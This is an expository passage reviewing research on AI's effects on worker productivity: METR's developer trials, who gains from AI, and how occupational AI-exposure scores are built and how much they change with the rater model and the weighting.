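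METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten developers who had also taken part in the first trial now took 18 percent less time with AI than without it, with an interval from 38 percent less to 9 percent more. The 47 new recruits took 4 percent less time with AI, with an interval from 15 percent less to 9 percent more. Each interval includes zero effect.

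METR considers these estimates unreliable and probably too low, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, though the lower pay, $50 an hour instead of $150, may also have contributed. Between 30 and 50 percent of participants said they had held back some tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI but twenty without it. If all tasks took equally long without AI, and AI halved the time for a quarter of them and didn't change the rest, it would save 12.5 percent of the total time. But the trial would find no effect if developers withheld that quarter. Developers who ran several AI agents at once also found it hard to say how long each task had taken.

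*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) examined whether AI's effect differed between tasks in this second trial. AI cut the time by an estimated 6 percent overall and by 12 percent on tasks where developers had expected a large saving. This suggests that developers had some idea where AI would help, but the overall effect is so uncertain that a difference of this size is weak evidence. The tasks most promising for AI may also never have entered the trial.

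Evidence from outside randomised trials suggests much larger gains with the tools of 2026. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) examined 5,305 records of seven staff members working with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in January. An AI model estimated how long each task would have taken by hand, and its estimates implied that the staff worked 1.5 to 13 times faster on these tasks. The method covers only tasks that people chose to give to the agent, and it relies on the model's estimates because nobody did the tasks by hand.

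Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. From this, Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' output, assuming that the new code was as good and as concise as the old. This is Kwa's own opinion, and some METR colleagues disagree. The 2025 slowdown is therefore poor evidence about developers today, but no randomised trial shows how much they now gain.

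### Do gains follow difficulty or skill?

The most common finding in these studies is that less skilled workers gain most, but the consultants' experiment is weaker evidence for this than it looks. With AI, consultants in the lower half at baseline improved by 31 percent on the shoe project, and those in the upper half by 11 percent. These figures compare each person's two scores and include only people who used AI. A reader of One Useful Thing pointed out that someone who scored badly at first through bad luck would probably have done better the second time even without AI, an effect called regression to the mean.

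Luck could have contributed a lot to the improvement. Among consultants with the same access to AI, each extra point at baseline went with only about 0.17 more points on the shoe project. Two thirds of the group had AI, which may have weakened this link by helping weaker consultants catch up. Splitting the consultants without AI into the same two halves would show how much of the improvement was due to chance.

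Cruces, Fernández Meijide and Galiani (2026), in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, avoid this problem by grouping people by education, which doesn't depend on luck in a test. They paid 1,174 adults aged 25 to 45 to solve a business problem, with or without an AI assistant. People at all education levels gained from AI, but those with less education gained much more. In a follow-up without AI, differences between education groups remained, so the assistant had narrowed the gap in people's submitted work more than the gap in what they could do alone.

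Other trials show different patterns. Dell'Acqua and colleagues cite an experiment with law exams in which the weakest students gained a great deal from AI and the strongest did worse with it. In a study of small business owners in Kenya, high performers benefited from AI advice and low performers tended to do worse. Anand and Idan (2026), in *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, randomly assigned people to study a technical subject with AI or with traditional materials. Skill at getting useful answers from the AI, filtering them and checking them predicted who gained, but grades and prior knowledge did not. People who lacked this skill gained little or lost. Giving participants a diagram of the subject's main concepts made the results less unequal.

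A task's difficulty is also a poor guide to whether AI will help. The consultants' two assignments were designed to be equally complex, but AI improved their work on one and worsened it on the other. In METR's first trial, AI slowed developers more on work they knew well. The kind of task may matter more than its difficulty. Dell'Acqua and colleagues cite earlier research which found that AI helped people more with creating content than with making decisions, and their own experiment fits that pattern.

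Most of these results fit a simple explanation, which is that AI helps when it does a task better or faster than the person would alone and the person can spot its mistakes. A new support agent can gain a lot from good suggested replies, but code written without regard to a project's history is of little use to a developer who has worked on it for five years. Most consultants could solve the strategy case themselves, so following GPT-4 could only hurt them. The business owners in Kenya may have differed in how well they could tell good advice from bad.

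This explanation was formed after the results were known, and none of these trials was designed to test it. A good test would draw many tasks at random from workers' jobs and measure how well the same workers do them with AI, how well they do them alone, and how well the AI does them alone. METR's experience suggests that recruiting for such a test would be hard, because many developers now refuse to do half their work without AI.

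## How occupations are scored for exposure, and how the scores relate to pay

Even with more than 60,000 ratings, the MIT survey did not produce a reliable ranking of occupations, and the experiments with workers cover only a few jobs. To score every occupation, economists mostly use an easier method. They compare written job descriptions, usually from O\*NET, with evidence or opinions about what AI can do, without running a model on the work itself. Three of these scores appear in much of the research, one based on patents, one on human abilities and one on individual tasks.

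### Matching patents to tasks

The economist Michael Webb treated patents as a record of what inventors are trying to make machines do. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on the Labor Market* (2020), he extracted verb-noun pairs from the text of AI patents and looked for the same pairs in O\*NET's task descriptions. For example, if many AI patents mention classifying documents, an occupation whose tasks include classifying documents gets a higher score. He used the same method to make separate scores for robots and ordinary software.

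This method doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of what AI can do. But a patented invention may never have worked or reached a workplace, and matching words misses tasks that a patent describes in different terms. *The Impact of AI Innovations on U.S. Occupations* (2023), which also uses patents, notes that the approach has limitations. Webb's score predates ChatGPT, so it reflects an earlier generation of AI.

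### Linking AI progress to human abilities

Felten, Raj and Seamans, in *Occupational, industry, and geographic exposure to artificial intelligence* (2021), started from abilities. They took ten applications of AI, including image recognition, translation, language modelling and playing strategy games, and the 52 abilities that O\*NET uses to describe occupations, such as written comprehension and arm-hand steadiness. About 2,000 online gig workers judged how closely each application was related to each ability, according to Eckhardt and Goldschlag (2025), in *AI and Jobs: The Final Word*. Adding up an ability's ten ratings gives its exposure, *A*. The score for an occupation is then

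sum of (*A* × *L* × *I*) / sum of (*L* × *I*)

where the sums run over the 52 abilities, and *L* and *I* are O\*NET's ratings of how prevalent and how important each ability is in that occupation.

Suppose, with invented figures, that there were only two abilities, written comprehension with an exposure of 8 and arm-hand steadiness with an exposure of 2. If an occupation's weights (*L* × *I*) are 20 for comprehension and 5 for steadiness, it scores (8 × 20 + 2 × 5) / 25, or 6.8. With the weights reversed, it scores 3.2. The score is a weighted average over abilities, and the calculation doesn't use tasks. It has no natural unit, so it can rank occupations but can't give the share of a job that AI could help with.

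After ChatGPT appeared, *How will Language Modelers like ChatGPT Affect Occupations and Industries?* (Felten, Raj and Seamans, 2023) recalculated the scores with language modelling as the only application. Genetic counsellors, financial examiners and actuaries had led the original list, while telemarketers and university teachers of English, foreign languages and history led the new one. Yet the old and new scores had a correlation of 0.979 across all occupations, so dropping the other nine applications, among them image recognition and video games, hardly changed the overall ranking. The gig workers probably linked much the same abilities to every kind of AI, in which case the scores depend little on what any particular system can do.

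### Rating each task

*GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023) rated the tasks themselves. Three of the paper's four authors worked at OpenAI, and *Science* published a short version in 2024. For each of 19,265 task statements from O\*NET, the study judged whether a language model could at least halve the time a person needs, at the same quality. Quality counts as the same if the person who receives the work would not notice or care that a model had helped. The study puts each task into one of four classes. The paralegal tasks in the table are illustrations, not ratings from the study.

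| Class | Meaning | Possible paralegal task | Credit in the main score |
|---|---|---|---|
| E0 | The model saves little or no time, or makes the result worse | Meeting a client | 0 |
| E1 | A chatbot such as ChatGPT could at least halve the time by itself | Drafting a routine letter | 1 |
| E2 | The chatbot alone could not, but software built on the model could | Finding a clause somewhere in the firm's files | 0.5 |
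| E3 | The saving depends on software that can handle images | Describing photographs for an exhibit list | 0.5 |

Eloundou and colleagues treat E3 as part of E2 in all their results. They call the 50 percent threshold somewhat arbitrary, but chose it because it was easy for raters to apply, and set it high because they expected real savings to be smaller than the raters estimated. If AI could shorten a task by only a third, even with extra software, the saving would fall between "minimal" and "half", and a rater would presumably have to label the task E0.

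Both people and an early version of GPT-4 did the rating. The human raters were the researchers themselves and contractors who had reviewed the output of OpenAI's models. They mostly rated general work activities, which the researchers then matched to tasks, and usually didn't know which occupation an activity belonged to. For example, the activity "execute sales or other financial transactions" covers both a casino cashier who cashes checks in person and an online merchant who emails a receipt. GPT-4 rated every task together with its occupation. People and GPT-4 sometimes chose different classes, which matters a good deal for some occupations.

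The last step is an average:

score = share of E1 + 0.5 × share of E2 and E3

Suppose a worker spends 30 percent of the week on E1 tasks, 40 percent on E2 tasks and 30 percent on E0 tasks. The score is 0.30 + 0.5 × 0.40 = 0.50. Eloundou and colleagues also report a lower score that counts only E1 (0.30 here) and an upper score that counts E2 in full (0.70). Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026) point out in *Who Counts as Exposed?* that no data can settle whether E2 should count as half.

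O\*NET doesn't record hours, so Eloundou and colleagues averaged over tasks. In most of the occupation scores they gave tasks labeled "core" in O\*NET twice the weight of "supplemental" ones, and in some analyses they weighted all tasks equally. Suppose the worker above has ten tasks that take equal time, three of them E1, four E2 and three E0. If the three E1 tasks are supplemental and the rest are core, the score falls from 0.50 to (3 + 4) / 17, or 0.41, although the work is the same. Ignoring how much a task matters also produces odd results, such as barbers coming out as fairly exposed, which Eloundou and colleagues themselves call curious.

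By the main score, 80 percent of American workers were in occupations where at least a tenth of the tasks were exposed, and 19 percent were in occupations where at least half were. The average occupation scored 0.30 when humans rated the tasks and 0.34 when GPT-4 did. When only tasks that a chatbot could speed up by itself counted as exposed, the average was 0.14 with both sets of ratings.

### How an average hides a jagged frontier

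The raters judged whether AI could save time on a task. They had no information on how often it succeeds, although success largely decides how much time a worker saves. The GDPval results show how demanding the test is for long tasks. In the formula of Patwardhan and colleagues, a professional reviews the model's output and redoes the task by hand if it isn't good enough. For this to halve the total time, the win rate has to be at least

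0.5 + (*M* + *R*) / *H*

With their average times for the model (*M*), the review (*R*) and the professional working alone (*H*), the required success rate is about 78 percent. The best model of February 2026 reached only 74 percent, even counting ties, so by this calculation AI would not have passed the halving test on the average GDPval task. The formula is somewhat pessimistic, and short tasks may be quicker to check. Still, a rater who reads only a task description cannot do this calculation.

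The MIT survey also shows a gap between rated exposure and success. Workers accepted only 60 percent of the answers, even though GPT-4 had screened out tasks where a language model would save little time. A task that AI gets right almost every time and one it gets right half the time can both be rated E1. In 2023, when some models still had trouble with basic arithmetic, GPT-4 rated all of mathematicians' tasks E1.

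Averaging also loses information that the classes record. An archivist might spend half the week writing catalogue entries (E1) and the other half helping visitors and moving boxes (E0). A stock controller's tasks might all be E2, because AI could speed them up only through software connected to the firm's inventory system. Both occupations score 0.50. The archivist could use a chatbot today, but only for half the job. The stock controller's job would not change until somebody built the software, and then all of it could change at once.

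The lower and upper figures would distinguish the archivist (0.50 and 0.50) from the stock controller (0 and 1). But researchers who look for effects on employment usually need one number per occupation, and they tend to use the main score. General paediatricians score 48 percent, according to Mouchel and colleagues, but readers can't tell from that score alone whether the exposed part is the paperwork or the diagnosis.

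Eloundou and colleagues acknowledge many of these problems, including that their raters had limited knowledge of other people's jobs and that an occupation may be more than a list of tasks. Lund, Euyang and colleagues found in *AI Exposure Scores* (2026) that policy analysts often leave out these warnings when they reuse the scores, and that work on who will benefit or lose from AI still relies on the 2023 figures.

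### Where exposure rises with pay, and where it stops

Eloundou and colleagues found that better-paid occupations tend to be more exposed, with many exceptions in both directions. The clearest figures come from O\*NET's five Job Zones, which group occupations by the education, experience and training they require.

| Job Zone and preparation | Example | Median pay | Score (people) | Score (GPT-4) | Workers in occupations scoring above 0.5 |
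|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: up to 3 months | Dishwashers | $30,000 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0% |
| 2: 3 to 12 months | Customer service representatives | $38,000 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 6.1% |
| 3: 1 to 2 years | Electricians | $55,000 | 0.26 | 0.32 | 10.6% |
| 4: 2 to 4 years | Database administrators | $77,000 | 0.47 | 0.51 | 34.5% |
| 5: 4 years or more | Lawyers, pharmacists | $82,000 | 0.43 | 0.45 | 26.5% |

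Exposure rises steeply up to Zone 4, then falls slightly in Zone 5, although pay keeps rising. The skills that occupations need may explain the dip. Eloundou and colleagues found that, among occupations with similar needs for other skills, those relying most on programming scored 0.62 higher than those relying on it least. Writing raised scores by 0.47 on the same comparison, while science lowered them by 0.23 and critical thinking by 0.20. Many Zone 5 occupations, which take the longest to prepare for, depend heavily on both science and critical thinking.

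The pattern was similar for education. Workers with bachelor's, master's or professional degrees were more exposed than those with no formal qualifications, but people who had attended college without finishing a degree were also highly exposed.

Felten and colleagues also found a strong positive relationship between exposure and both mean and median pay. They matched their language-modelling scores to 2021 wages for 708 occupations, then sorted the occupations into 20 equal groups by score. Averaging within groups hides exceptions, so the graph looks tidier than a plot of individual occupations would. Eckhardt and Goldschlag used the original version of the score and found that the most exposed fifth of workers were better paid and more likely to have degrees. Men and women were about equally represented in that fifth, but men made up 70 percent of the least exposed fifth.

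Acemoglu, Autor and colleagues (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, compared three exposure scores across the wage scale. Webb's score rose strongly with pay. The score by Felten and colleagues was high for managers and professionals but also for office staff, who earn much less. The third, "suitability for machine learning", was high for office and sales jobs and low for professional ones, and had no systematic relationship with pay. Brynjolfsson, Mitchell and Rock built it by having online workers answer 23 questions about O\*NET's descriptions.

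The scores conflict most for office staff. Felten and colleagues rate them as highly exposed, while Webb gives them a low score for AI, because AI patents address very little of their work, and a high score for ordinary software. Both views may be reasonable. Clerical work is mostly handling text and records, which language models do well, but much of it was already a target for software long before ChatGPT. Whether a clerk counts as "exposed to AI" therefore depends on which technology the researcher has in mind, and that choice also partly determines whether AI appears to reach mainly the well paid.

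### Why scores that favour desk work rise with pay

Language models read and write text. Any exposure score that reflects this will be high for desk jobs and low for jobs that involve lifting, cleaning or repairing things. Desk jobs pay more on average, so the score will rise with pay, even if pay has nothing to do with how well AI does the work.

Higher-paid occupations are not always more exposed. In the data of Eloundou and colleagues, trades that people enter through apprenticeships, which are manual, had median pay of about $56,000 and an exposure score of only 0.04. Occupations that need only short on-the-job training paid about $33,000 and scored 0.21. The relationship between pay and exposure also weakened when Eloundou and colleagues controlled for earlier automation scores and for how much routine manual and routine cognitive work each occupation involves. With those controls, a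 doubling of pay went with a GPT-4 exposure rating only about 0.04 higher. The human rating was about 0.02 higher, a difference statistically indistinguishable from zero.

Rai (2026) goes further in *Do AI Occupational-Exposure Scores Measure AI?*, arguing that two of the most cited scores are largely relabeled measures of cognitive work. Rai compared the scores of 773 occupations with one index of the cognitive ability each requires and another of its manual demands.

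| | Felten and colleagues | Eloundou and colleagues (GPT-4) | Webb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with cognitive index | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.13 |
| Correlation with manual index | −0.91 | −0.83 | not given |
| Correlation with the Felten score | | 0.86 | 0.03 |
| Link with pay after allowing for cognitive content | Reverses | Reverses | Does not reverse |

A correlation of −0.91 means that the manual index alone accounts for about 83 percent of the variation in the score by Felten and colleagues. Rai also found that a single factor accounts for about 88 percent of the variation among the AI applications in that score, which helps explain why dropping nine of them made little difference. The reversal in the last row means that, among occupations with similar cognitive demands, the better-paid ones tend to be less exposed.

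The scores could be correct despite the high correlations, because a perfect measure of exposure to language models would also be high for cognitive work, where the models are useful. Part of the correlation may also be built in, since Felten and colleagues calculate their score from ratings of abilities, many of which are cognitive. When two measures are this closely correlated, the part of one that the other doesn't explain is small and noisy, so the reversed link with pay is less certain than the correlations.

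This criticism matters most when researchers use the scores to look for effects of AI. If a score is nearly a measure of desk work, anything else that affects office jobs, such as a slump in hiring after a boom, will look like an effect of AI. In Rai's example, wages in exposed occupations appeared to diverge from other wages before ChatGPT came out, as if employers had foreseen it, but the divergence almost disappears after controlling for the cognitive content of the work. Rai therefore recommends that researchers control for cognitive content whenever they use either score.

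This criticism doesn't apply to Webb's score, but that doesn't make it a better measure. It has almost no correlation with the other two scores, so Webb's score, the other two, or all three must be measuring something other than exposure to today's AI. Rai notes that nobody has tested whether Webb's score measures what it is meant to. Rai also calls its link with pay modest, while Acemoglu and colleagues found a strong one. The difference may come from their method. They drew a smooth curve through the occupations ranked by wage, and such a curve can slope clearly even when individual occupations are widely scattered around it.

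The reversed link with pay fits an earlier result from the MIT survey, which left out most hands-on tasks and so compared occupations mainly on their written work. In that survey, AI had its lowest success rates in six of the seven best-paid job families. Rai's result comes from ratings and the survey's from graded answers, and both have weaknesses. Together, though, they suggest that rated exposure rises with pay because better-paid jobs contain more desk work, and that AI may be no better, and possibly worse, at that work than at the desk work in lower-paid jobs.

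### Exposure and working conditions

Companies often promote automation as relief from work that is dull, dirty or dangerous. In November 2026, *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* (Yu 2026) tested whether AI exposure is highest in such work. Yu built an index for 754 occupations from 21 of O\*NET's ratings of working conditions, such as hazards, outdoor work, repetition and lack of freedom to decide how to work. To measure exposure, Yu used the score by Felten and colleagues and the GPT-4 ratings from Eloundou and colleagues.

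More exposed occupations had better conditions on both scores. With the GPT-4 ratings, an occupation one standard deviation more exposed scored 0.67 standard deviations lower on the index of bad conditions. The gap fell to 0.35 when only occupations in the same job family were compared, so about half of it came from differences between broad kinds of work, such as construction and finance.

Yu then controlled for four physical demands (climbing, kneeling, bending and standing), which reduced the gap within job families from 0.34 to 0.09 in the 736 occupations with complete data. Also controlling for preparation and pay left the gap at about 0.10, with a confidence interval from 0.21 lower to 0.02 higher, which includes zero. With the score by Felten and colleagues, a gap of 0.19 remained, and its interval excluded zero. The four physical demands therefore account for most of the link between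 the GPT-4 ratings and working conditions, which supports Rai's argument that the scores mainly separate desk work from physical work.

A job can be dull because it is repetitive or because it gives the worker little freedom. On the GPT-4 ratings, workers in more exposed occupations had clearly more freedom to choose their tasks and priorities, but their work was not clearly less repetitive. AI could still relieve some tedium in offices, since a language model might well take over repetitive work such as processing similar claims forms all day.

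Yu also found 286 occupations with worse conditions than the median and exposure at or below the median on both scores. They included construction labourers, truck drivers, nursing assistants, restaurant cooks and housekeeping cleaners. These occupations accounted for 41 million jobs, nearly a third of those in the sample, and their median pay was about $46,000. Low exposure to language models doesn't protect these workers from other technology, such as robots or software that assigns their shifts.

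## How much exposure scores depend on the rater and the weights

The most widely used exposure scores depend on who rates the tasks and how the ratings are weighted, neither of which is visible in the finished ranking. GPT-4 rated each task, and Eloundou and colleagues gave half credit to tasks that AI could speed up only with extra software. When researchers varied both choices in 2026, the number of American workers counted as exposed changed by tens of millions.

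### The same tasks rated by four models

Yin, Vu and Persico (2026), in *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?*, had OpenAI's GPT-5, Google's Gemini 2.5 and Anthropic's Claude 4.5 rate the same task descriptions using the 2023 rubric, then compared the ratings with GPT-4's. Average exposure differed 3.6-fold between models and agreement was as low as 57 percent, even though only the rater changed.

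Some occupations' exposure scores changed a lot depending on which AI model did the rating. According to the Financial Times' *Who decides which jobs AI will take?*, economists were 10 percent exposed when GPT-4 did the rating, just over 50 percent with GPT-5 and 80 percent with Claude. Northwestern University's *Should AI Be Measuring AI?* reports that Claude rated accountants as highly exposed, while Gemini rated them as much less exposed.

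Summaries of the study differ on how many occupations the models rated as highly exposed. The article from Northwestern, where Yin works, gives a range of 3 to 51 percent of occupations, depending on the model, and a range of 14 to 51 percent for the share of the average job's tasks that were exposed. Yin's opinion piece, *Workers deserve more honest estimates of AI job risk* (IZA World of Labor, 2026), gives 14 to 51 percent as the share of occupations. The Northwestern version is probably right, because 51 divided by 14 is 3.6, the ratio the working paper reports for average exposure.

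Lund and colleagues report that the models' ratings differed most for supervisors and for jobs that mix mental and physical work, and least for purely physical or purely linguistic work. Claude rated jobs from chief executive to factory supervisor as highly exposed, while Gemini rated the same jobs very low. The difference may come from how each model interpreted the question. A supervisor's task of giving instructions to staff could mean writing a rota, which AI does quickly, or standing on the factory floor and noticing that someone is struggling.

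The rubric also turns small differences between estimates into different labels. If one model estimates that AI would cut the time for a task by 45 percent and another estimates 55 percent, the first has to label the task E0 and the second E1. Models agreed far more closely on the learnability scores of Tomei and Klein Teeselink, which average eight ratings on a ten-point scale, though those ratings measure something different.

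A single model's ratings can also change with its settings. In *Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors*, Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026) changed only the temperature, which controls how much chance enters a model's answers. Raising it from 0 to 1 changed the class of more than 20 percent of tasks. When the models also received news reports and research abstracts about what AI can do, the figure fell below 1.6 percent. The evidence made the ratings much more repeatable, but a model given the same passages twice could repeat the same mistake.

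### What a change of rater does to employment estimates

Economists often use exposure scores in "difference-in-differences" comparisons, which measure whether employment changed more in highly exposed occupations or places than in less exposed ones. Yin and colleagues ran these comparisons with each model's scores. For individual workers, the size of the estimated effect varied 2.4-fold across models. For counties, the estimates ranged from a statistically significant fall in employment to a rise that was not significant.

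Some of the 2.4-fold difference may come only from the scale of the scores. Suppose employment in an occupation falls by 2 percent compared with an unexposed one. If one model scores the occupation 0.2 and another scores it 0.4, the estimated effect of moving from no exposure to full exposure is a 10 percent fall with the first score and a 5 percent fall with the second, even though both estimates describe the same 2 percent fall.

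The estimated effect can change sign only if the models order the counties differently, not just score them on different scales. The models disagree most about particular kinds of job, such as supervisory roles, so their errors aren't purely random. Purely random errors would tend to shrink the estimate towards zero, but if employment in those jobs is also changing for other reasons, the choice of model can raise or lower the estimate. Yin and colleagues call this kind of error "non-classical" measurement error.

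The estimated rise in employment with exposure under one model's ratings was statistically insignificant, so it is compatible with no effect or a small loss. The opinion piece overstates this result when it says that higher exposure predicted employment gains. The result does show that a study could have found job losses using one model's ratings and none using another's, but it doesn't show which finding would have been right.

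### Credit for software that nobody has built

The choice of weights can affect a score as much as the choice of rater. The hypothetical worker in the last section, who spends 30 percent of the week on E1 tasks and 40 percent on E2 tasks, scores 0.30, 0.50 or 0.70 when E2 tasks have a weight of 0, 0.5 or 1.

Now suppose a second rater puts 40 percent of the same week in E1, 15 percent in E2 and 45 percent in E0. Compared with the first rater, this one thinks a chatbot can already do more of the job and future software could add less. The job scores 0.40 with no credit for E2, 0.475 with half credit and 0.55 with full credit. With both raters' labels unchanged, the second rater's score is higher than the first's when E2 earns no credit, equal at a credit of 0.4 and lower at full credit.

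Mouchel and colleagues found the same pattern in real ratings in November 2026. They had seven open-weight models rate all 18,796 occupation-task pairs in O\*NET, using a rubric updated to describe a 2026 chatbot that can browse the web and work in ordinary office software. They weighted the tasks by estimates of how workers divide their time. In 2023, GPT-4 put 41.4 percent of tasks in E2 or E3, while the seven models, when given evidence, put 12 to 24 percent there. Six of the seven also put more tasks in E1 than GPT-4 did.

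The credit given to E2 and E3 therefore determines which index gives a higher count of exposed workers. The table shows the number of American workers, in millions, in occupations that score above 0.5.

| Credit for E2 and E3 | GPT-4's 2023 ratings | Seven models with evidence | Seven models with evidence, fitted to Claude usage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.5 | 13.9 | 8.6 |
| 0.25 | 10.5 | 23.9 | 16.8 |
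| 0.5 | 36.2 | 39.0 | 30.1 |
| 0.75 | 61.5 | 46.0 | 38.0 |
| 1 | 74.1 | 48.7 | 45.0 |

Both new versions count more workers as exposed than the 2023 ratings do when unbuilt software gets no credit, and far fewer when it gets full credit. The 2023 count is especially sensitive to changes in the credit around the usual value of 0.5, because so many of GPT-4's ratings were E2. An occupation with 10 percent of its time in E1 and 85 percent in E2 scores about 0.31 at a credit of 0.25 and 0.525 at a credit of 0.5, which puts it over the threshold.

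Mouchel and colleagues call the credit given to E2 tasks a normative choice, but a study's purpose often suggests how much to give. A study of what workers could do with a chatbot this year should give E2 little or no credit. A government planning training for the next decade has reason to give it more, and data on how quickly firms build the software that E2 tasks require would help it decide how much.

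It is less clear why the new ratings contain so few E2 tasks. The 2026 rubric counts software that would have been an add-on in 2023 as part of the standard chatbot, which should move some tasks from E2 to E1. But the models and the instructions also changed, so the comparison with GPT-4 can't separate progress in AI from a stricter reading of the rubric.

### How evidence and fitting move exposure up the pay scale

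Mouchel and colleagues also measured the effect of their own additions to the prompt. In half of the runs, each model received only the rubric and a description of the job and task. In the other half, it also received up to five passages from news reports and research abstracts, six O\*NET ratings of working conditions, such as how often the job involves face-to-face discussion, and an instruction to split the task into steps and judge it by the step that takes up most of the time.

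The researchers then combined the seven models' ratings into a plain average and a weighted average, with the weights chosen to match records of which tasks people use Claude for. The table gives E2 and E3 half credit throughout.

| Version | Average task score | Workers in occupations above 0.5 | Average exposure of best-paid fifth of workers divided by that of lowest-paid fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
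| GPT-4's 2023 ratings | 0.348 | 36.2 million | 2.8 |
| Seven models, plain average | 0.465 | 69.0 million | 2.9 |
| Seven models, fitted to usage | 0.377 | 49.9 million | 4.7 |
| Seven models with evidence, plain average | 0.311 | 39.0 million | 3.9 |
| Seven models with evidence, fitted to usage | 0.257 | 30.1 million | 4.9 |

Evidence and fitting both lower the scores, and both lower them proportionally more for low-paid workers. Together they reduce average exposure from 0.177 to 0.086 in the lowest-paid fifth of workers and from 0.498 to 0.418 in the best-paid fifth. The gap between the two groups hardly changes, from 0.32 to 0.33, so exposure shifts towards higher-paid workers mainly in proportional terms. The shift would still matter a great deal to a retraining programme that used 0.5 as its cutoff. The share of the lowest-paid fifth in occupations above the cutoff drops from 4.7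 to 0.5 percent, while the share of the best-paid fifth rises from 34.2 to 38.4 percent.

Scores for individual occupations changed much more. Paralegals' scores rose from 0.53 to 0.86 and market research analysts' from 0.50 to 0.89, since much of their work is with documents. Scores for general paediatricians fell from 0.48 to 0.05 and for court reporters from 0.96 to 0.21. The instruction to judge a task by its slowest part explains some of the falls. If a paediatrician spends most of an appointment examining a child, writing notes faster won't halve the appointment's length.

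Fitting lowers scores partly because only 7.6 percent of the tasks had enough recorded Claude use to count. The target is therefore zero for most tasks, and the best match gives the most weight to the model with the lowest ratings. Qwen3 received 51 percent of the weight, and two models received none. Claude's users also do mostly knowledge work, which pulls the index towards better-paid jobs whether or not AI could help elsewhere. The evidence has a similar bias, because business and technology news covers office software far better than physical work. Mouchel and colleagues therefore recommend the unfitted version for describing what AI can do, and warn against reading a low score as proof that a job is safe.

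### Using 2023 scores in 2026 studies

Many recent studies still use the original ratings. Yu's study of working conditions used them as its main measure of exposure to language models, and Lund and colleagues trace them through studies by universities, governments and AI companies from 2024 to 2026. Over that time, the leading models' score on Epoch AI's index of general capability rose by about 26 percent. The rise shows how much the technology has changed since GPT-4 rated the tasks, but it doesn't mean that 26 percent more tasks are exposed, because the index measures performance on benchmarks.

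Old ratings cause the most error when a study depends on who is exposed now. If AI can now speed up most of a paralegal's work, a 2026 hiring study that scores paralegals at 0.53 puts them in the wrong group, which makes the difference between exposed and unexposed workers harder to measure. The ratings are more defensible for studies of 2023 and 2024, when they described the tools people had.

Applying the scores to other countries adds further errors. O\*NET describes American jobs, so researchers elsewhere have to match its occupations to their own classifications. Lund and colleagues cite a Danish study that could examine only the occupations with a clean match. O\*NET also has no separate category for data workers, who label and check the material that AI models learn from. Many of them work outside the United States.

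When a newer model re-rates the same tasks, the change in scores mixes progress in AI with a change of rater. GPT-5 rated tasks as roughly twice as exposed as GPT-4 had. Some of the rise may reflect real progress, because GPT-5's training data included information about more capable systems. But Gemini 2.5 is also much newer than GPT-4, and it gave the lowest estimates of the four models. Yin and colleagues argue that rerunning an old rubric with a new model introduces a systematic bias relative to the original scores.

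The 2023 ratings still contain some useful information. Anthropic reported in 2026 that 97 percent of the tasks it had seen people use Claude for were rated feasible in 2023. That is much better than chance, since GPT-4 had rated about 55 percent of all tasks feasible. But the test is lenient, because a rater who calls more than half of all tasks feasible will miss few of the ones that people try. Authorising drug refills was rated fully exposed, although Anthropic had not seen anyone use Claude for it.

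### The case for ratings

Ratings can cover a task before anyone has tried to use AI for it. The Financial Times newsletter reports that GPT-4's ratings match current AI use better than those of newer models, but suggests that the newer ratings may match use in 2028. This is a reasonable defence of the newer ratings, though nobody can check it yet. The comparison may favour GPT-4 because some records of use depend on its ratings. Anthropic's measure, for example, can't count AI as being used for a task if the 2023 scores rated that task E0.

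Rankings may also be more stable than the scores themselves. The fitted index by Mouchel and colleagues has far lower scores than the 2023 ratings, but the two rank occupations in nearly the same order when E2 gets half credit, with a Spearman correlation of 0.92. The correlation drops to 0.54 when only E1 counts. Yin, however, says that different models' rankings of the jobs most at risk barely correlate. Both findings can be true because an average of seven models is less erratic than any one of them, but researchers can't assume that a single model's ranking is reliable.

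Very broad comparisons depend less on the choice of measure. *The Jagged Global Economy* (Murugan, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) combined occupational scores with employment data for 141 countries and found that Luxembourg, the most exposed, scored 2.6 times as high as Burundi, the least. The results changed little with other exposure measures. But the share of workers in white-collar jobs alone accounts for 91 percent of the variation between countries, and almost any score will separate office work from farming. The research brief *Workers' exposure to AI* (2026) also notes that indices differ widely but that better-paid occupations are the most exposed across measures. Such agreement is little evidence of whether an accountant is more exposed than an economist.

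Equitable Growth's *Estimating AI exposure is useful for research* describes exposure scores as conjecture that is useful for now because the United States has no detailed data on how workers use AI. The practical question is how to improve the conjectures.

### Proposed remedies

Yin and colleagues recommend that any study using AI-generated scores report results from several models. An employment effect that appears with every model's scores is less likely to be a quirk of one rater, and readers should know if an effect appears with only one model's scores.

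Mouchel and colleagues offer some evidence that averaging the models' scores helps. They paired tasks that people had used Claude for with tasks that they hadn't, and checked which scored higher. Among tasks that GPT-4 had rated as feasible, its 2023 ratings scored the used task higher 54 percent of the time, barely above chance, while the four versions of the seven-model index did so 64 to 67 percent of the time. Giving the models evidence didn't improve this ranking, so the gain came from the new panel of models and its rubric.

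Averaging the models' scores can't remove errors that the models share. Three of the seven models come from the Qwen family, all seven are much smaller than the leading systems they were judging, and no workers checked the labels. Averaging also hides disagreement. If one model scores economists at 0.1 and another at 0.8, the average of 0.45 is far from both scores, so a study should report the range as well.

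Combining different kinds of score may help more, because their errors are less alike. Lund and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Frank, Ahn and Moro that combined five exposure scores, some from before ChatGPT. The scores were weakly and sometimes negatively correlated, and none predicted unemployment risk well on its own. Together they explained 29.8 percent of the variation in unemployment risk across occupations. But the combination gave more weight to the more informative scores, so this figure measures how well it fits past unemployment, which has many causes besides AI.

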